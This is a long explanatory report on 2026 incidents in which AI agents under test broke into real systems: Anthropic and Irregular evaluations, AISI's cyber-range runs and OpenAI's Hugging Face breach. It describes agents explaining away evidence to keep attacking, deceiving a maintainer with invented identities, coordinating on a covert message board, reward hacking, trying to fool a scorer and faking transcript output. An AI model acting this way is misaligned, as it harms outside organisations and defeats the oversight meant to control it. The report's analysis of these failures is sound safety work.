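In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. A year later, that was still true. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, had a summary of the comments but was still inviting more. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.)

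### The case for anonymity

Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules would also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that less anonymity can expose people to harassment at home, deter whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. A dissident may publish documents through an agent for the same reason she uses a pseudonym. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. A US law that required agents to display their operators' names on whatever they publish would probably face a challenge on similar grounds.

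Identifiers create privacy risks even if they don't include names. Websites could use a lasting ID to follow an agent from site to site, as they follow browsers with cookies, and an assistant that handles someone's shopping and correspondence would reveal a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that advertisers, political campaigns or governments could try to influence particular people through their agents. In the scheme proposed by South and colleagues, the identity provider could see which services each agent visits. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service, or using credentials that reveal only the necessary facts. But one of the main reasons for having identifiers was to connect an agent's misconduct across several sites, and separate pseudonyms would make that harder.

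A better compromise is to verify the operator's identity but keep it confidential unless there is a legal reason to reveal it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information, much as internet providers hold subscribers' details and can disclose them in a criminal investigation. They leave open who could request it and on what grounds. For civil claims, US courts already have a workable model. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for their claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Under that test, Shambaugh would have had to show that the invented facts were defamatory, and the operator would have stayed anonymous if the agent had only called him insecure.

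This compromise has drawbacks. Hackers could steal the intermediary's records, and a government could demand them with little justification. Applying to a court also takes time and money, which a volunteer may not want to spend over a blog post. The burden would be smaller if the rule covered only the riskiest uses. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in areas such as financial transactions and contact with real people, and thought that agents without IDs should still be able to use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

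GitHub could apply the same idea by verifying the operators of accounts that publish without human review. This rule would have covered MJ Rathbun, whose profile presented it as an agent. An operator trying to avoid the rule could claim that a human ran the account, and GitHub would then have to look for signs of automation, such as 59 hours of activity with no break for sleep.

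## Agents that attacked real targets during tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

MJ Rathbun's operator ran an agent on the internet and paid little attention to what it did. In the summer of 2026, two organisations that test AI models discovered that they had also lost track of what their agents were doing. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported that agents in its own tests had tried to deceive strangers online. The testers had told the agents to attack only targets built for the exercise. The agents already had internet access, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did before they breached Hugging Face.

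### Three organisations in six runs

The exercises were "capture the flag" tests, in which a tester hides secret information on a simulated network and tells the agent to break in and find it. Developers use these tests to learn how much a model could help a criminal. They switch off the filters that would normally block such work so they can measure the most the model can do.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The model had entered real systems in six of them. Anthropic started contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed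 the intrusions.

All six runs took place in or through environments built by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Credentials and a database at a company whose name matched the fictional target's | Wrote that the system was real, and continued in all four runs |
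| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 outside computers that installed its malicious software package, then a security company's database | Considered that it might be on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Unreleased research model (one run) | An unrelated company's systems, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Treated them as part of the exercise for most of the run, then recognised a real company and stopped |

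Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued itself out of this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When outside security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 described the scanners as scripted parts of the exercise. The public registry where it had published the package automatically removed it after about an hour.

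Opus 4.7 did more harm to the company it attacked than Anthropic's July disclosure suggested. That disclosure mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, adds that in one of the four runs the model downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

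The September assessment also discloses a fourth incident, which the July search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail, and seven later attempts also failed. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

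### Whether this was mainly an operational failure

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment means that a model acts as its developer intends. There is a good case for this view. The models were told to attack, were falsely assured that nothing they could reach was real, and had no list of systems that were off limits. One model's fictional target also had the same name as a real company. A sealed network would have prevented all of the break-ins.

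Opus 4.7's conduct is hard to fit into this account, because the model did not think its target was simulated. Anthropic said in July that the model took the real company to be part of the exercise. To test such explanations, Anthropic replayed the recorded runs from chosen points, changed the evidence the model saw and counted how often it carried on. Anthropic also interrupted the replays with questions. Opus 4.7 answered yes 89 per cent of the time when asked whether the target was a real company, and 75 per cent of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. But when then asked who had given that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that it had none.

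In the replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, and Opus 4.7 still acted against it about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without altering anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model could therefore respect a limit on its authority when told of one, but it almost never asked whether there was one. A human security tester who came across a real company during an exercise would be expected to check with the client before going further, even if the network allowed access.

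Mythos 5 may not have been mistaken in any ordinary sense. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during its run, one at a time and without context. The copies identified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system, whereas the model had done so about 1 per cent of the time during the run. In another experiment, Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. It abandoned that route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

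Anthropic withdrew its July judgement because of these results. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written about them. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

The research model that stopped was Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July. But in the replays it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. When the instructions included a way to end a broken task without penalty, the same model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. This result and the eight failed attempts to quit by the early version of Opus 4.6 are evidence for the operational view. A model with no way out of an impossible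 task is more likely to look for a target elsewhere.

The open connection explains how the models could reach strangers' computers, but not why two of them kept attacking after writing that the computers were, or might be, real. Anthropic had already named both kinds of failure by 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The experiments are limited because they concern a handful of transcripts, other language models graded most of the answers, and Anthropic was investigating itself. But its conclusions became less favourable to the company as the work went on, which is some reason to trust them.

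Newer models have improved but are still not safe. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in those tests.

Anthropic tested new monitors that review transcripts after the fact. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's own argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

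### Anthropic, Irregular and Meta

Irregular, which several leading AI companies hire to test their models, gave its own explanation some weeks later in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular says its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain. They normally check for this, but the domain was obscure and they missed it. The models' instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all runs stayed there. In a handful, the model went instead to the real domain, which it could reach because internet access was unintentionally open.

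Irregular's explanation accounts for only part of what Anthropic reported. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three July incidents. All three involved the open connection, but only the one with Opus 4.7 involved a matching name.

Either company could have discovered that the network was not sealed. Irregular had configured it. Anthropic had set the agents running, written their prompt and removed their usual safeguards, so it had at least as much reason to check. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened. Anthropic admits that its security work earlier in the year overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The two companies in effect shared the role of operator, so each could easily assume that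 the other had handled containment.

Irregular argues that such incidents are hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity even when nothing goes wrong. It adds that customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours. These are fair points about monitoring, but a weaker excuse for not testing the connection beforehand, which would have taken little time. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that some security specialists have criticised the companies for failing to design their test environments securely.

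Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, cannot shift any of their responsibility to the model. If the way Mythos 5 reasoned was part of the cause, Anthropic is responsible for that part because it trained the model. The change of view between July and September therefore affects how responsibility is divided between the two companies. Both were at fault for the open network connection, but Irregular had no part in training a model to explain away evidence.

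Irregular thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real domain was poorly protected and most leading models found it easy to exploit. That may be right about the models' skill, but it is less convincing about their restraint, which varied a good deal. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, Opus 4.7 held back about 17 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82 per cent.

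Other developers had the same problem. On 5 August Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access. The model then exploited a security vulnerability in an outside service, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). ComplexDiscovery also connects Irregular's environments with an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face breach, and CyberScoop names the model involved as GPT-5.6 Sol.

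Irregular doesn't name any customers, but it confirms that the later disclosures concern the same underlying fault as Anthropic's and that a few customers' models were involved in the case of the matching name. Several developers' models may therefore have broken into one small company's system. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

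Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, the contractor it shared with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is generous to the contractor but doesn't promise anyone compensation. The difference has little practical value for the company that lost its users' data, since it had not agreed to take part in anyone's tests.

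Anthropic has since set out rules that it asks every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope. Prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In these tests the claim was false, and it gave the models a reason to dismiss whatever they saw. An instruction would have applied even with the connection open.

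### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

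AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under another name. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

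Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, describes it as "genie behavior", which fits AISI's explanation that the agent was still trying to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave the public alone, because it had not thought this necessary.

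Mistaking the test for a simulation is a weaker excuse here than in Anthropic's tests, because the internet access was real and intended. That mistake may still have contributed. AISI is not sure when the agent recognized that its actions had effects outside the exercise, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The AISI incident also weakens the reassurance in Anthropic's September assessment, which found that its models had never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The assessment did not cover AISI's runs, in which Mythos 5 disguised its earlier activity. One agent in those runs also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

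### How often it happened

AISI published the number of runs for two of the seven models. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, roughly seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally prone to this, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance just under 2 per cent of the time. That would normally be fair evidence that the models really differ.

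But the runs were not independent. Some agents picked up accounts and material that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so one agent's misconduct made it easier for others to misbehave. The number of actions is an even less reliable measure, because most of the 19 belonged to a single agent's long campaign. Counting that campaign as one event would give a much smaller total for the same behavior.

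If Mythos 5 happened to receive more of the faulty prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's mistake would explain part of the gap between them. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence that they stay in bounds, since they averaged about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds in one run in ten would still complete nine runs without an incident nearly 40 per cent of the time.

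The 21 per cent figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had removed the filters, set a difficult hacking task and left the internet open. Customers do not normally get Mythos 5 in that form. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,501, is not a good general estimate either, because most of its models presumably had a target they could reach and no reason to look further. Both figures depend mainly on how often the testers happened to create conditions in which a model might attack a real target.

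### The reviewer, and a public body as operator

The attack on the open-source project failed because a human maintainer read the proposed code, recognised that it was malicious and rejected it. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

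This defence is fragile because maintainers like Scott Shambaugh already have a surge of AI-written contributions to check. The false identities were also an attempt to exploit the fact that a reviewer who is unsure about a change may be reassured if several apparently unconnected people support it. An agent can invent such supporters with almost no effort. If the maintainer had given in, the malicious code could have reached everyone who installed the next version.

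AISI was the operator and ran the test environment without a contractor. It chose the open connection, had the filters removed and wrote the faulty prompts. It had the skills to know better, and says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI explains that open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

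The timing makes this harder to excuse. The first out-of-scope action in AISI's tests took place on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By then Anthropic had halted its own cybersecurity evaluations and identified what Mythos 5 had done, but it did not publish this until 30 July. Neither AISI's report nor Anthropic's July disclosure mentions a warning to AISI in between. If Anthropic had warned AISI on 24 July, AISI might well have postponed the tests.

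Still, the people the agent approached learned who was behind it within about a week, which Shambaugh never did. The false identities would have looked like several strangers to the maintainer, but AISI had the logs that tied them to one agent. It stopped the runs, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, and published an account under its own name. A public body has no product to protect and answers to ministers and Parliament, so it has less reason than a company to keep quiet.

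AISI does have a reputation to protect, however, and its role makes the failure more awkward. The government set it up to find dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, but AISI's own evaluation exposed people on GitHub to such behaviour, making them part of a government experiment without their consent. AISI also relies on developers to give it models without filters. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers would seem to apply whenever AISI tests an unreleased Claude model without filters, which would let a company set safety conditions for the public body that evaluates it. The conditions are sensible, but it would be better if AISI's own standards were at least as strict.

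### Independent review

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations that caused them. Both Anthropic and AISI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed by 9 September, covers all four Anthropic incidents. It allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks, and METR and Anthropic can extend it. AISI was still working out the scope of its own review with METR when it published its report.

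METR does not appear to have published findings from either review by early December 2026. In October it published a different assessment of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. METR can test Anthropic's arguments using the report alone, but it needs the transcripts to check the company's account of what the models did.

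METR also runs evaluations, so it checked whether agents had hacked outsiders during its own tests. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of this, and that a fuller account would follow. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, so an initial scan by any evaluator deserves some caution.

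## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's agents had reached strangers' computers through a connection someone had left open by mistake, but OpenAI had closed its agents' connection. Its agents got around the closure by building on methods that agents had shared with one another since May. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity three times before the breach. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so it had no testing contractor to share the blame with.

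### The first messages

OpenAI runs each agent in its own sandbox when it trains or tests a model. Many tasks require common software packages, so agents could fetch these from an internal store that used a product called Artifactory and had its own internet connection.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began with tasks that agents had no proper way to complete. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried for a long time to reach the internet through the store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the store asking other agents to upload a file it lacked.

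Agents began to find such notes the next day, and they started using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using what they had read on the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. In its account, OpenAI does not name the team or explain what the team did in response. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to put their own material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

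### Two decisions to carry on

The next warnings came during ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Each is a capture-the-flag exercise in which the agent must use one particular flaw in a program to reach a hidden flag. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over the store. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

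This is the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to defend. Irregular's point that hacking tests produce suspicious-looking logs might excuse someone who ignored the alert, but OpenAI's responders had investigated it and understood what the agents were doing.

The test ran until 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it failed. Responders then found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had had administrator control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and built a new store, which incidentally erased the message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

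According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had described it on 27 June. The leaders treated the outage as a software flaw and repaired it. The agents still had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a shared service. By 8 July they had a new board and had reached the internet again.

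### The intrusion

On 9 July, an agent took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. This gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of the company's own credentials, and by that afternoon agents were running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

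At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Outside reviewers could not establish why, but they suspect that an external process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI decided to stop the attack.

The agents reached the following systems:

| Whose system | What the agents did | Known consequences |
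|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets | No sign of tampering with public models; agents copied a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| A customer of Modal | Took control of one application | Used it to attack Hugging Face; Modal's own platform was unaffected |
| A user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Entered the account with leaked credentials | Stored stolen credentials and attack tools there |
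| Two account holders on two other services | Read what was in the accounts | None reported |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator control of a research cluster | No effect on customer data, according to OpenAI |

Agents also copied some of the private Hugging Face data into public pages on the same platform, where strangers could have opened it.

OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. But about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The public version has safeguards, which OpenAI had switched off for the test. One of these agents repeated the main attack on another Hugging Face server.

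### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data.

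To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. For a time, Hugging Face was working under tighter restrictions than the attacking agents, because OpenAI had switched off comparable filters for them.

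OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with a tool made for security research. OpenAI had known for nearly three weeks that agents in one of its security tests were moving through its network. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI connected the two facts, though someone who knew both might well have checked the company's own logs that day.

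Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials. The alert concerned agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the network name of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation. Attributing the attack required evidence from both companies.

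OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The technical report shows that the team first discovered the later attack on OpenAI itself, and that only the investigation that followed led it to Hugging Face.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. But over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on it around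 the start of the attack soon joined the attack.

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work, issuing roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents asked one another to keep away from shared files and vetoed plans they thought unwise. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the others, and one reluctant volunteer was told that its sacrifice would save "hundreds".

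This cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and once gave their peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky step. They also had trouble telling who had written a message, because any agent could post under another's name. After a mix-up on 13 July, one agent introduced digital signatures. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and 429 signed messages had appeared. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

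No agent had the authority to permit an attack on Hugging Face, but some treated other agents' messages as permission. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead, reasoning that it now had authorisation.

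The transcripts show that many of the agents knew they were cheating, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in early coverage on 29 July that the models might not have seen it that way. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

A few agents refused to join. Others kept to limits that look odd given the rest of their conduct. One proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach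 anyone and did not look for one.

### Why the agents did not give up

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved before.

Many of the tasks probably have no proper solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If so, models must have "solved" some impossible tasks in unintended ways, since only 22 per cent of the tasks had gone unsolved by all of OpenAI's models. A test that rewards such answers overstates a model's skill and hides its willingness to cheat.

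OpenAI had given some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, to measure the most the models could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board. These agents had a task they could not finish, as did the early Claude model whose attempts to quit failed. OpenAI does not report that its agents tried to quit, but it found that they rarely gave up on any task and turned to more extreme methods over time.

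Training had made this behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. One agent in training had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the exercise, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI found that reward hacking and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common during the training that contributed to the research model.

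OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, using a tool provided for that purpose. It believes the habit of collaborating carried over to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. Some agents in training had already learned to share data through improvised channels, and this became more common as training went on.

Finally, OpenAI ran the test without most of the safeguards it uses for customers. Turning off the filters against hacking made sense in a test of hacking skill, but OpenAI had no such reason to leave the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) unmonitored. It already monitored most of its internal programming agents this way. It did not monitor the agents in these tests, so nobody was reading when they wrote openly about cheating and attacking Hugging Face.

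### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI said its models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the ExploitGym test. METR and Redwood Research disagreed, because the agents already had the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the review, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat that let them produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task.

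The agents did not simply submit these flags, because they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. An agent that had already seen its flag considered itself "poisoned", because its transcript contained the evidence. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

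The reviewers used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, so by this count OpenAI's explanation fits a sizeable minority of the agents. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for either reason.

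By 26 August, the two accounts agreed more closely. OpenAI's summary still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the right flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. That belief was wrong because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have hidden them better. But agents that want to deceive an examiner may respond to a stricter one with more elaborate deception. Some of OpenAI's agents had already learned to make their transcripts show false results for commands they had run. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though every case it noticed was a small and obvious trial.

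OpenAI, by contrast, says in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, or OpenAI meant only attempts to change a log after it was written. This matters because investigators of any future incident would rely on the same kind of record.

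According to both accounts, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. One exception was an agent that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "diagnostics", apparently to make it look harmless.

### The limits of the outside review

Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore did not cover the training in which agents first learned to communicate, the observation in late May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Its scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The review is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it contains almost no evidence about why people at OpenAI failed to stop them.

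OpenAI also supplied the transcripts. At first it handed over about 285 that its staff had selected. After the reviewers objected that the set was incomplete, it added nearly 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check what was missing, the reviewers took 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board that week. This strong check makes it unlikely that OpenAI withheld a large part of the record from that period.

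A more serious weakness is that the reviewers could not read most of this material themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that the change labelled "diagnostics" was malicious. The reviewers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected one.

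OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the review notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced its choices about wording and redactions, though not its main conclusions.

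Critics thought these terms too restrictive. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who argued that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access and called for dozens of independent investigators with as much time as they need. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to a plane crash inquiry that begins after someone has destroyed the wreckage. This comparison goes too far for the week in question, because the reviewers had most of the record for it. It is fairer for May and June, when the message board that OpenAI later erased was in use.

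### What OpenAI told the public

In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated and did not mention the message board or the July outage. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

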